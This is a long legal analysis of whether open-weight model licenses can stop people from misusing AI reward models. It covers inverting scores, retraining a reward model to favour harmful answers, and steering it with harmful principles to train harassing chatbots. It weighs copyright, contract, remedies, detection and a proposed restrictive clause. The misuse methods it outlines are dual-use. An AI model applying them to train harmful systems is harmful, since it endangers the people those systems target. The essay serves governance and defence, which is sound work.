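The user could reasonably reply that a guardrail usually means a filter or a trained refusal that stops a model from doing something, while a reward model scores whatever text it receives. The clause also lists guardrails next to encryption and authentication, which block access, so a court might read the word in that narrower sense.

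The clause applies less clearly to score inversion, because the misuser runs the reward model exactly as NVIDIA built it and only reverses the score afterward. NVIDIA would have to persuade a court that reversing a score outside the model "bypasses" something in the model.

The clause would be even harder to apply to someone who gives the model a harmful principle. NVIDIA's October 2025 model reads a conversation together with a principle, such as "correctness", and judges whether the answer fulfills it. The score is the strength of the model's "Yes" minus the strength of its "No". A misuser could write a principle that favors cruelty or deception without modifying the weights or editing the scores. Applying the user's principle is the model's advertised purpose, so it is difficult to say which guardrail the misuser has disabled. NVIDIA's model card reports no test with harmful principles,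 so the model may not follow them reliably.

The June 2026 reward model also accepts principles from the user, and there the clause no longer applies at all.

### Google's change and the reasons for permissive terms

Google's terms for older Gemma models forbid any use that violates the law or a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Google may terminate the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict usage "remotely or otherwise", but it has no evident way to do so on a machine that runs the weights offline.

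On April 2, 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has none of these provisions. The older terms still apply to earlier Gemma models, including the one Skywork used to build its 27-billion-parameter reward model. A developer who builds a reward model on Gemma 4 inherits no use restrictions and doesn't have to impose any on others.

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives autonomy, control and clarity as the reasons for its standard license terms. Developers can build on the models "however they see fit", run them privately on their own machines, and rely on standard terms instead of prescriptive ones. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, so even small doubts about the terms affect many projects.

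Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, described OpenMDW in the Linux Foundation's announcement as a simpler and more consistent standard for open models. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) had objected to community licenses that exclude groups of users or use cases. *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, from another model developer, Arcee AI, instead cites the ambiguity that arises when software licenses cover weights, data and documentation.

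Academic researchers found it complicated to choose separate licenses for different parts of a release, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Linux Foundation's request to have OpenMDW-1.1 recognized as an open-source license. NVIDIA had adopted the new license for 19 models by August 2026.

These arguments are about convenience and legal certainty. The switch shows that two large developers decided they could do without the restrictive licenses they already had. It is not evidence that such restrictions fail, because Google, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation did not say in their announcements whether the older ones had prevented any harm.

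Dolan affirmed that OpenMDW-1.1 meets the Open Source Definition, the standard that the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licenses. The definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, so a developer who adds even a narrow ban on harmful training can no longer call the license open source by that standard.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, chiefly those on technical documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a license does not qualify if it limits use to research or noncommercial purposes, or restricts use above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses have such a user threshold, so they probably do not qualify, regardless of their acceptable use policy.

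The guidelines appear to leave room for specific safety terms, provided they are proportionate and address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A narrow ban on training models to cause serious injury could probably meet those conditions, but a long list of prohibited uses that includes lawful and fairly harmless activities would be harder to defend.

The question will not arise for many reward models. The Commission's working test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, images or video and whether its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. A conventional reward model outputs a single number, so it does not meet the first criterion. NVIDIA's June 2026 model is a more plausible candidate because it generates text before its scores and has 550 billion weights, but its license has no use restriction that could endanger the exemption.

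### What a longer list of forbidden uses would add

None of the eleven releases uses a RAIL license, the type with the most detailed restrictions. A well-known example is OpenRAIL-M from BigScience, the international research project that built the language model BLOOM. The license forbids using a model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, defame or harass people, or spread false information or personal data to harm someone. Users also may not impersonate others without consent or publish machine-generated content without disclosing its origin.

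The list of forbidden uses also includes discrimination, exploiting vulnerable groups, and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. It covers medical advice too, as well as uses in law enforcement or immigration, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

Much of this wording concerns the content a model generates and what people do with it. A reward model outputs a score, which is not itself defamatory. Someone who privately uses those scores to train a model to harass people has not yet harassed anyone, although a licensor could argue that harassment was the purpose of the training. Other restrictions are too broad. The ban on medical advice covers both careful and dangerous advice, so it would prohibit a useful medical assistant as well as the harmful one in Puri and Prakash's example.

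Apache 2.0, OpenMDW-1.1, OpenRAIL-M and NVIDIA's licenses do not mention score inversion, preference inversion or the training of harmful policies. Apart from the guardrail clause, the closest provision is in Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, which forbids deliberately circumventing safety measures. That policy applies to the two smallest Llama-based models in Skywork-Reward-V2. As with the guardrail clause, it is unclear what counts as a safety measure in a reward model.

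A developer could write a more direct clause, such as one that forbids using the scores, reversed or not, to train a model toward answers that would seriously injure people. Apache 2.0 lets developers add their own terms to modified versions, so even a team that starts from Qwen3 could include this clause. It would cover only that team's new model, and people could still download and misuse the Skywork models, whose Apache license has no such clause.

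## Whether the terms reach a model trained with the reward scores

A policy trained with a reward model's scores contains none of the reward model's weights. The license can still cover the policy if it defines derivatives to include models trained with those scores. Otherwise, the license can only restrict what people do with the reward model itself.

### How four licenses define a derivative

NVIDIA's June 2024 license defines a Derivative Model as a modification of the model, a work based on it, or any other derivative work, and adds, "An output is not a Derivative Model." A reward model outputs scores, so the scores are not Derivative Models. A policy trained with those scores is not an output of the reward model, so the exclusion doesn't settle whether the policy is a Derivative Model. NVIDIA would have to argue that the policy is a work "based on" the reward model.

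NVIDIA's later wording counts against that reading. The October 2025 version of the license requires people to credit Cosmos, a group of NVIDIA models that handle several kinds of data. It lists using a Cosmos model to create a Derivative Model separately from using its outputs to train an AI model. The second item would be largely redundant if a model trained on outputs were already a Derivative Model. NVIDIA's permissive agreement of April 2026 is even clearer, because it excludes works that "remain separable from" the licensed one, which fairly describes a policy in its own file.

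BigScience (2022) wrote a broader definition of a derivative for OpenRAIL-M. It covers any other model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output", if the aim is to make that model "perform similarly" to the original. Google uses nearly the same wording in its Gemma terms and adds that outputs are not derivatives. Both definitions give distillation as an example, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another.

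Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) permits derivative works without defining them. It also requires anyone who uses "any outputs or results" of Llama to train an AI model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. A score is surely a result, so this rule fits a reward-trained policy better than anything in the other three licenses, but it only requires the name. A misuser could also argue that the rule covers only Meta's own materials, while the scores came from Skywork's retrained model.

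The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) found in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* that Meta's July 2024 license dropped the April version's ban on using Llama or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Under that ban, training a non-Llama policy with the reward scores would have been a breach even if the policy was harmless.

### Whether a policy can "perform similarly" to a scorer

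The phrase "perform similarly" fits distillation because the teacher and student models do the same job. A reward model scores answers and a policy writes them, so on an ordinary reading they do not perform similarly.

A licensor does have a cleverer argument, based on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranging the formula recovers the gap between two answers' scores from the policy's probabilities:

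r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(new A / starting A) − ln(new B / starting B)]

Here "new A" is the policy's probability of giving answer A after training, and "starting A" is its probability before training. In the earlier example with β at 5, training moved the two answers from 50 percent each to 57.4 and 42.6 percent. The equation gives a gap of about 1.5, which matches the difference between the reward model's scores of 2.0 and 0.5. An ideally trained policy can therefore also serve as a scorer that ranks answers in the same order as the reward model.

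This argument fails in the cases the licensor most needs it to cover. If the trainer reversed the scores, the calculation gives −1.5, so the policy ranks the answers in the opposite order. If the trainer first retrained the reward model to favor harmful answers, the policy resembles the altered copy rather than the original. Real training also falls short of the ideal. Most importantly, both definitions depend on the purpose of the transfer, and someone training a chatbot to harass people is not trying to copy a reward model.

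Other developers have built reward models on Gemma, such as Skywork's larger 2024 model. Under the Gemma terms, a model trained with the scores from one of these is compared with Gemma itself, a general language model that also writes text. A fluent chatbot resembles Gemma in writing text, but so does every other chatbot, and Google would still have to show that the trainer intended the resemblance.

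BigCode, the research project that built the code-writing model StarCoder, removed the similarity test from its version of OpenRAIL-M. The revised definition covers any model created by transferring patterns from the weights or output, whatever the purpose. BigCode's FAQ lists this definition among the main changes and gives a model trained on synthetic data as an example. A score carries far less information than a page of synthetic text, so a trainer could deny that scores transfer any patterns. Even so, this definition is the most likely to cover a policy trained with the scores. It would also cover harmless policies, and their developers would have to pass on the restrictions whenever they shared those policies.

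In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what counts as a derivative of open-weight models in general. They list distilled models as possible derivatives, and even in-context learning, in which a user changes a model's behavior through examples in the prompt. Users steer Hong and colleagues' reward model this way, which leaves no altered file that a licensor could call a derivative.

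### Three acts under four licenses

Suppose someone downloads a reward model and does three things. They retrain it to favor harassing answers and republish it, privately use its scores to train a policy that harasses people, and publish that policy for people who have never seen the license. The table assumes that each license applies directly to the reward model and that the policy started from a permissively licensed model. A policy that started from Llama or an older Gemma model would be an ordinary modification of that model and subject to that model's license.

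| License | Retraining and republishing the reward model | Training the harmful policy in private | Publishing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, June 2024 | Breach by the republisher only if the purpose is unlawful. Recipients may get different terms. | Breach by the trainer only if the purpose is unlawful. Nobody else has any duty. | No duty to pass on terms. The ban on unlawful use still binds the trainer. Recipients probably owe NVIDIA nothing. |
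| OpenRAIL-M, from BigScience | Breach by the republisher if they omit the restrictions or the notice of changes, or if the purpose is forbidden. The restrictions passed on bind recipients. | Probable breach by the trainer if the aim is a forbidden use. Nobody else has any duty. | Breach by the trainer for omitting the restrictions only if the policy is a derivative, which is doubtful. Otherwise, recipients owe nothing. |
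| Gemma terms, from Google | Same as OpenRAIL-M, with Google's list of forbidden uses. | Breach by the trainer if the use is illegal or on Google's list. Nobody else has any duty. | Same as OpenRAIL-M. |
| Llama 3.2 license, from Meta | Breach by the republisher if they omit the license or the Llama name, or violate the use policy. Meta's terms bind recipients. | Breach by the trainer if the use is illegal or violates the use policy. The naming rule does not apply yet. | Breach by the trainer if the policy's name does not start with "Llama". Recipients probably owe Meta nothing. |

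All four licenses treat an altered reward model as a modification, but making one is not in itself a breach, because the licenses allow retraining. They mostly regulate how people distribute the result. Someone could republish a reward model that favors harmful answers, attach every required restriction, and comply with the distribution terms, although the licensor could still object to the purpose.

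NVIDIA requires less of republishers, who may offer an altered version under "different license terms" and have to include NVIDIA's agreement only with the original model. NVIDIA also states in the agreement that anyone who uses a derivative accepts its terms. That is hard to reconcile with letting republishers choose other terms, and a court would have to decide whether the agreement binds someone who never saw it.

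BigScience and Google require prominent notices on changed files. A supply-chain attacker who passes off a tampered reward model as the original has to leave these notices out, which could breach the terms. The licensor could then point to the breach by comparing the files, without proving that the change was harmful.

Whether a ban covers private training depends on small differences in wording. NVIDIA's June 2024 ban covers use "for any purpose" that violates the law, so an illegal plan might be enough to break it. BigScience's ban on using the model to "harass others" is harder to apply before there is a victim. McDuff and colleagues' summary of harassment clauses includes a ban on acts that "facilitate" harassment, which would cover the training much more clearly.

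People who download the published policy have not agreed to any terms for the reward model. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion of a similar problem on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argued that a license could bind someone who downloaded a model together with its terms, but not someone who had worked only with the model's outputs and may never have seen the license. The policy's users are even further removed from the reward model, because they never handle its scores.

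If a model trained with the reward scores is not a derivative of the reward model, the trainer may keep it even after their license ends. On termination, Google requires users to delete Gemma and its derivatives, and Meta requires them to delete the Llama materials.

### Restricting the use instead of the derivative

A use restriction applies to the person who accepted the license and to what they did with the reward model, so the trainer's breach in the second act does not depend on how the license defines a derivative. OpenRAIL-M makes this fairly explicit, since BigScience counts running the model as a use and requires that uses of its output also comply with the license. A trainer could not avoid the restriction by arguing that the scores had already left the model.

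The license's definition of a derivative matters mainly for those who receive the trained policy later. A developer trying to stop harmful training therefore gains more from a well-written use restriction than from a broader definition.

Some licenses restrict outputs directly. NVIDIA's Community Model License, which is stricter than its Open Model License, forbids using "any output or results" to develop or improve other companies' AI models without written approval. That covers reward scores, but it also blocks the main legitimate use of a reward model. InstaDeep, an AI company, limits a comparable ban to commercial models that are "similar to the Licenced Models", which again raises the question of what counts as similar. Both clauses seem better suited to keeping out competitors than to preventing harm.

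NVIDIA's guardrail clause also restricts an act, but it probably does not apply to score inversion. The clause covers only guardrails "contained in the Model", and NVIDIA defines the Model as the weights, software, configuration files and other material it shared. A trainer who inverts the scores in their own code changes none of this material.

If a court treated preference inversion as disabling a guardrail, the person who retrained the model would lose their license. A policy they had already trained would be unaffected unless it was a derivative.

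### Where vague wording helps and hurts

Loose wording sometimes helps the licensor. The phrase "works based on the Model" leaves room to argue that a policy is a derivative, and a cautious company may choose another reward model to avoid a dispute. Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, agrees that a credible legal threat can deter people, at least those who can be found and held to account, but he thinks OpenRAIL-M makes the threat weaker than it could be.

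One of Mitchell's objections is that the license requires the restrictions to be passed on as "an enforceable provision" without making clear who may enforce it. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He cannot tell from the license whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company that improved the model would have to.

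Mitchell also objects to a sentence that tells distributors to "require" their users to comply. He would add that users must agree to comply, because lawyers associate the word "agree" with a contract. BigCode's version does say "You agree" before the restrictions.

Mitchell suggests that a stronger license could require distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developer. It could also let victims enforce the restrictions. These changes would help most when someone republishes an altered reward model. They would do little about a harmful model trained with the reward scores unless the license also covered that model as a derivative.

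McDuff and colleagues worry more about the number of different licenses. They sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types and interviewed four developers who had used licenses of this kind. One developer said people found it hard to tell one license from another. They recommend standard clauses that developers can adapt to their field, perhaps with an online tool that assembles the license.

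Standard clauses would answer part of Mitchell's criticism because a correction could spread to many licenses at once, but mistakes would spread the same way. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, the main changes in Stable Diffusion's version of OpenRAIL-M were a new preamble and the removal of two use restrictions. That version presumably inherited both sentences Mitchell criticizes. None of the 22 clause types specifically covers training another model to cause harm, so a standard assembled from them would leave the same gap for reward models.

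### A two-sentence clause for reward models

A developer could avoid the dispute over derivatives by restricting the training itself:

> You may not use the Model, any altered version of it, or scores from either (reversed or not) to train any model, including the Model itself, with the aim of making it give or favor answers likely to cause people serious harm. Research meant to understand or prevent such behavior is exempt if you do not put the trained model into service and you share it only with people who accept this clause.

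The words "reversed or not" in the first sentence cover score inversion. The sentence also covers preference inversion, because a retrained reward model favors harmful answers even though it doesn't write any. It would also be a breach to train a harmful policy with scores from a reward model steered by bad examples.

The words "with the aim" exclude accidents, such as the flipped sign in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. They also protect a developer who reverses the scores to train a filter, because the developer's aim is to catch dangerous answers.

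The clause does not cover someone who samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the lowest score, because that involves no training. It also does not bind someone who downloads the harmful policy without any terms attached. The clause also needs a definition of "serious harm" that is not too broad. BigCode counts reputational damage as harm, for example, and under that definition a model that writes harsh restaurant reviews might qualify.

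Without the second sentence, the clause would forbid useful safety research. Puri and Prakash deliberately trained reward models to favor harmful advice, which the first sentence prohibits. The exemption would allow their experiment if they did not deploy the altered models. They could send the weights to another laboratory to check the results, but they could post them publicly only if people had to accept the clause before downloading them.

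Someone misusing a reward model could also call their work research. McDuff and colleagues' list suggests a stricter test in a clause on medical advice, which makes an exception for internal research under "independent and accountable oversight". A university could probably meet that standard, but a student working alone often could not. The limits on service and sharing are fairer to small research groups, though they do less to expose a false claim of research before the harmful policy appears.

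Another option is to make researchers ask permission. In its post introducing the license, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative advises people to contact the licensor if a forbidden use seems harmless. This would work poorly for safety research, because someone looking for flaws in a company's reward model would need that company's consent. Chae and colleagues argue that explicit boundaries and safe harbors give researchers more legal certainty. They propose a revised Apache license that would state which uses of a model's outputs are allowed, including training other models.

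## What gives a model license legal force

Copyright would give the developer of a reward model a stronger claim than contract, because it can be enforced even against people who never agreed to the license. But it is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in model weights. A contract claim doesn't require copyright, but the developer has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms.

### Whether weights have a copyright

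In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley argue that US copyright law probably does not protect model weights.

Henderson and Lemley start with authorship. Under US law, only a human can be an author, and the Copyright Office said in 2023 that this person must have had "creative control" over the work. It compared someone who prompts an image generator to a customer giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, because the developers choose the data and the method, but an automatic procedure sets each of the model's billions of numbers.

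They also argue that weights are functional. The Copyright Act does not protect a process or a method of operation, however original it is. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output, so they may be excluded even if they have a human author.

Ordinary software is a counterexample. Courts give copyright protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although it is functional and almost nobody can read it. Someone who downloads a reward model also copies the entire file, not just an idea in it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer writes source code by hand and a compiler only translates it, while nobody writes weights in any language. Their argument is persuasive on authorship but less so on function, since object code is about as functional as weights. The outcome may therefore depend on how much human choice a court requires.

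US copyright law protects a collection if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and a reward model's developer can point to some human choices. For example, Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers what kind of text to rate lowest, and Liu and colleagues had people check preference pairs under a strict protocol. But copyright would protect the selection of pairs, and a person who downloads the weights doesn't copy them. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that most training sets qualify, because developers largely assemble them with automatic filters.

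The software that comes with a model is probably copyrighted, but people can run the weights with other software. A developer could also train a model to memorize text that the developer owns, so that anyone who copied the weights would copy the text too. Henderson and Lemley don't expect companies to argue this in court. Authors who sue AI companies already claim that models contain copies of their books, and the companies would be conceding that claim.

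No court seems to have settled whether copyright covers model weights. Chae and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that there was no settled precedent, but they thought such copyright unlikely. The closest appellate ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, about an image whose owner named a computer system as its only author. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. required a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to the Garrett Ham Blog. The ruling does not decide how much a human has to contribute, so a company that named its engineers as a reward model's authors would have a better case than Thaler did.

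Other disputes concern whether weights infringe the copyright in the works used to train them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US statute doesn't resolve this either, and a Munich court took up the question in July 2026 in a lawsuit against the music generator Suno. Even if weights contain copies of songs or books, the copyrights in those works belong to the songwriters and authors, so they give the developer no claim against someone who misuses the model.

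### Conditions and covenants

Even if a court found a copyright in a reward model, breaking the license would be infringement only if the broken term was a condition, which limits the permission the license grants. Breaking a covenant, which is a promise, would only be a breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model trains. The license let people copy and modify the files provided that they kept the authors' names and described their changes. A company put some of the files into a commercial product and did neither. The appeals court ruled that these terms were conditions, partly because "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California law. The company could therefore be liable for copyright infringement even though the software was free.

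The court in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) was stricter. Blizzard had banned bots, programs that play automatically, from its online game World of Warcraft. The court ruled that players who used a bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, because the ban was not closely enough tied to copying, altering or any other act that the law reserves to copyright owners. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the license conditional on avoiding it.

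A behavioral-use clause looks much more like the ban on bots than like the rule about authors' names. Score inversion leaves the model unchanged, so a ban on doing it for a harmful purpose is probably a covenant, as is a ban on steering a reward model with bad examples.

The developer has a stronger copyright claim against preference inversion, because retraining produces an altered version of the model and copyright owners control who may make one. A license could permit all alterations except those that make the model favor harmful answers, and a court might well treat that limit as a condition. The duty to pass on restrictions when sharing the model is also a good candidate for a condition, since it closely resembles the terms in *Jacobsen*. The copyright claim is therefore weakest against score inversion, which is also the method that takes the fewest resources.

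Better drafting cannot entirely fix this. In California and the other western states where *MDY* is binding, breaking a clause infringes copyright only if the clause concerns an act reserved to the copyright owner, even if the license calls it a condition. Automatic termination, as in NVIDIA's guardrail clause, may partly solve the problem. Once the license has ended, the user needs new permission to load the weights into memory, because those courts treat loading as copying. But this also works only if copyright covers the weights.

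### When a download becomes a contract

US courts generally ask whether a user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a button on a page that mentioned the license only where they had to scroll down to see it. The court found that they had not agreed to the license. A court could reach the same conclusion about a web page that offers model weights with one click and leaves the license in a separate file.

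It is much safer to make users click "I agree" before the download starts. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta does this on the official pages for its Llama models, and they describe the legal requirements for a valid online contract as minimal. A developer can meet them fairly easily for the first download.

A license is harder to enforce against people who download later copies. People regularly re-upload models with different terms or none, and someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court refused to apply Facebook's terms to a company that had collected public pages without logging in. Some courts have enforced terms that are included with software and shown to each new user, but a person who republishes a reward model for harmful training is unlikely to keep the agreement screen.

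The developer could still sue the person who removed the terms, if that person had agreed to pass them on. Henderson and Lemley think this helps little when that person is an individual or a small business and the developer wants to stop someone else.

Developers can also weaken their own contracts. Chae and colleagues point out that a separate use policy conflicts with a standard open-source license on the same model, and that the license often overrides the policy. If a developer releases a reward model under Apache 2.0 and asks people on the download page not to misuse it, a court would probably treat that as a request and the license as unrestricted.

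### When copyright law overrides the contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because Congress left some things free for everyone to copy and private contracts could otherwise restrict that copying.

Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a database of telephone listings and resold the information online, although the license allowed only noncommercial use. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the license even though no one held a copyright in the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone.

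The federal appeals court in New York took a different approach in 2022. Genius, a website where fans write down song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court dismissed its claim as essentially an attempt to control copying. The same model license might therefore be enforceable in Chicago but not in New York.

A trial judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. The judge ruled that X could not use standard terms to set up a private copyright system for posts it did not own. He was less concerned about contracts that two experienced companies negotiate, and he thought state privacy laws should still apply because they serve a different purpose.

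Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to AI licenses. They expect bans on training competing models to do worst, because such bans both control copying and suppress competition. They think responsible-use clauses have a better chance. In their example, a group uses ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign, and OpenAI argues that it objects to the deception, not to the copying of text.

By this reasoning, a ban on training models to cause serious harm would be fairly easy to defend, while NVIDIA's ban on using outputs to improve other companies' models would be hard to defend. A judge who agreed with the *X Corp.* ruling might still object to standard terms that govern many thousands of downloads of a file nobody owns.

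One of Henderson and Lemley's arguments against copyright could help a developer's contract claim. If weights are only a method of operation, they may fall outside the subject matter of copyright. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that ideas fall outside it, so copyright law does not displace a state claim over them. Henderson and Lemley think the decision is wrong and hope other courts will ignore it. But a court that followed it could reject the developer's copyright and still allow the contract claim.

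Other federal laws probably would not help a developer much. Henderson and Lemley argue that removing a model's guardrails is neither hacking nor illegal circumvention of a technical lock. The user already has lawful access to all of the weights, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that misusing lawful access is not hacking under the federal statute. The Copyright Office said in 2024 that bypassing an AI model's guardrails is not circumvention. A guardrail clause like NVIDIA's therefore depends on the license itself.

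### Fastcase v. Alexi

A lawsuit between two legal research companies may indicate how a court reads license limits on AI use. In December 2021, Fastcase licensed its database of US court decisions to Alexi for "internal research purposes" and prohibited any commercial or competitive use. Fastcase sued Alexi on November 26, 2025. In its complaint, Fastcase interprets "internal research" as work by Alexi's staff lawyers who prepare memos for clients (Fastcase, 2025). According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase alleges that Alexi instead used the data to train and run a public AI research service.

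Alexi denies any breach, and LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026) reports its main arguments. Alexi argues that the research is still internal because only its own software searches the database, and that the contract never requires a human to do the work. It also says Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold AI-generated memos, so "commercial purposes" cannot mean every use in a paid product. Fastcase replies that Alexi's customers now direct the research themselves, and that automating it does not make it internal.

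The companies also disagree about whether Fastcase ended the license properly. Fastcase had to give Alexi 30 days' written notice of a breach and a chance to correct it. Alexi says the notice was too vague to show which features were the problem. Fastcase says that it identified the conduct and that Alexi refused to change anything.

Both companies asked Judge Richard Leon to decide the contract claims without a trial, and he scheduled a hearing for July 8, 2026. He does not appear to have ruled by early December.

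This is a much easier case than a reward model developer would usually have. The defendant is a known company that signed a contract, and much of the argument is over whether the contract permits what the company openly does. Even so, the two sides were still arguing over the meaning of three words months after the lawsuit began. Someone accused of harmful training could also dispute what they did and why.

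### What a court could order

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Fastcase is seeking a permanent one, along with damages, Alexi's profits, and the destruction of the trained model's weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. An order like this could take a company's product off the market. It would also be the best remedy for a developer who finds a company training a harmful policy, because the court could punish the company for keeping the weights.

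But a person who asks a court for an injunction normally has to show harm that money cannot repair. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi’s Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Leon refused an emergency order that would have restored Alexi's access to the database, because the harm Alexi claimed was "primarily economic". When *Jacobsen* went back to the trial court, the judge refused a preliminary injunction for lack of evidence of harm. A reward model's developer may have further difficulty if other people suffer most of the damage, although courts also consider the public interest.

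An injunction also does little about copies that have already spread, because it binds the defendant and people acting with the defendant, not strangers who downloaded the policy earlier. Copyright owners can ask websites to take copies down without going to court. Meta tried this in 2023 after its first Llama model began to circulate, but Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as copies multiplied and people started to contest the requests.

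#### Damages for misuse of a free model

Damages are even less promising for a developer who gives the model away. Suppose a small company releases a free reward model under a license that forbids harassment. Someone agrees to the license, uses the model's scores to train a policy that writes threats, and sells access to 200 subscribers at $20 a month. Six months of sales bring in $24,000, leaving a profit of $15,000 after $9,000 in computing costs. The victims spend $50,000 on lawyers and security.

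Contract damages normally put the developer where it would have been if the user had kept the promise. A user who kept it would have paid nothing, so the developer lost no fees. If the developer spent $4,000 tracing the breach, it might recover that, but each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers unless the contract provides otherwise. The victims' $50,000 is not the developer's loss, and courts take away the profit from a breach of contract only in exceptional cases.

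With a valid copyright, the developer could claim the part of the $15,000 profit that came from the infringement, perhaps half if the rest came from the user's own work. It could instead ask for statutory damages, which range from $750 to $30,000 per work and go up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To get statutory damages, the developer generally must have registered the copyright before the infringement began, and the Copyright Office might refuse to register weights.

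A license could set fixed damages, such as $100,000 for each breach. US courts enforce a fixed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but reject it as a penalty if it is far too high. The estimate is hard to defend when the developer loses no license fee. A developer that also sells the model commercially can at least point to a market price for commercial use, but there is no market price for permission to train a harassing chatbot.

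#### Termination and irrevocable grants

Terminating a license ends the user's permission but leaves the weights on their computer. If copyright protects the weights, running them afterward may be infringement. If it doesn't, the user never needed that permission. A contractual duty to delete every copy, like the one in Google's older Gemma terms, remains enforceable in principle, but the developer would still have to discover that the user had ignored it.

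An owner cannot withdraw an irrevocable license at will, but irrevocability does not necessarily excuse a breach. OpenRAIL-M's copyright grant is irrevocable but subject to the license's other terms, so a user who violates a true condition was never covered. NVIDIA's Nemotron license of December 2025, by contrast, ends only over certain infringement lawsuits, so NVIDIA could not terminate a user's license for training a dangerous policy, however strong the evidence.

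A second dispute over Fastcase's data shows how much more control a licensor has over future deliveries than over data it has already delivered. In 2017, the company ROSS paid $900,000 for a perpetual license to a database of court decisions and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. ROSS shut down in 2021 and now wants the updates to resume. Clio, which owns the database after several mergers, sued in October 2026 to avoid supplying them. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, notes that Clio is not challenging whatever rights ROSS still has in the data it already received.

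The developer of a reward model can refuse to give the next version to someone who misuses the current one. This matters to a company that relies on regular updates, but much less to someone who already has a model that works well enough.

### Europe and China

Copyright in weights is about as doubtful in the EU. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, points out that an automatic training process produces the weights, rather than a person writing each one. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that copyright does not cover what a program does or the format of its data files (The Leaflet, *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights*).

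EU law, unlike US law, also has a database right, which protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. Weights fit the law's definition of a database poorly, because it requires independent items that people can access individually, and one weight means nothing without the others. The EU's highest court also excludes money spent on creating data rather than collecting it. Even if a court treated weights as a protected database, the right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so NVIDIA could not use it for a model that it built in the United States.

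Contractual restrictions may be easier to enforce in Europe. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a company had collected flight data from an airline's website despite the site's terms. The court ruled that EU database law does not stop an owner from restricting the use of an unprotected database by contract. National contract law therefore determines whether the restrictions are enforceable, which avoids much of the American argument about preemption. The developer still has to show that the user agreed to the terms.

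Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-related work. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user's copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had chosen the prompts and settings. A developer could argue that training a reward model involves similar choices, although the case did not concern weights. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected a model's structure and parameters under unfair competition law, in a dispute over a comic-style video filter. That ruling helps a company whose competitor has copied its model, but it may not help against someone who trains a harmful policy and isn't a competitor.

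## How a licensor could detect misuse

A licensor cannot observe harmful training on a private machine. The finished policy can also stay there, so the licensor has to wait until something becomes public.

Anyone can download and examine the weights if the misuser releases the policy or republishes an altered reward model. If the policy is available only as an online service, an investigator can send it questions but can't see the weights. Tracing is easy when a paper or model card names the reward model, but a misuser who wants to hide the violation will leave the name out.

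### Recognizing a republished reward model

The most direct check is to compare two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two developers trained their models independently by measuring how similar the weights are. It then simulates many alternative versions of each model's weights to see how much similarity would arise by chance. The method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

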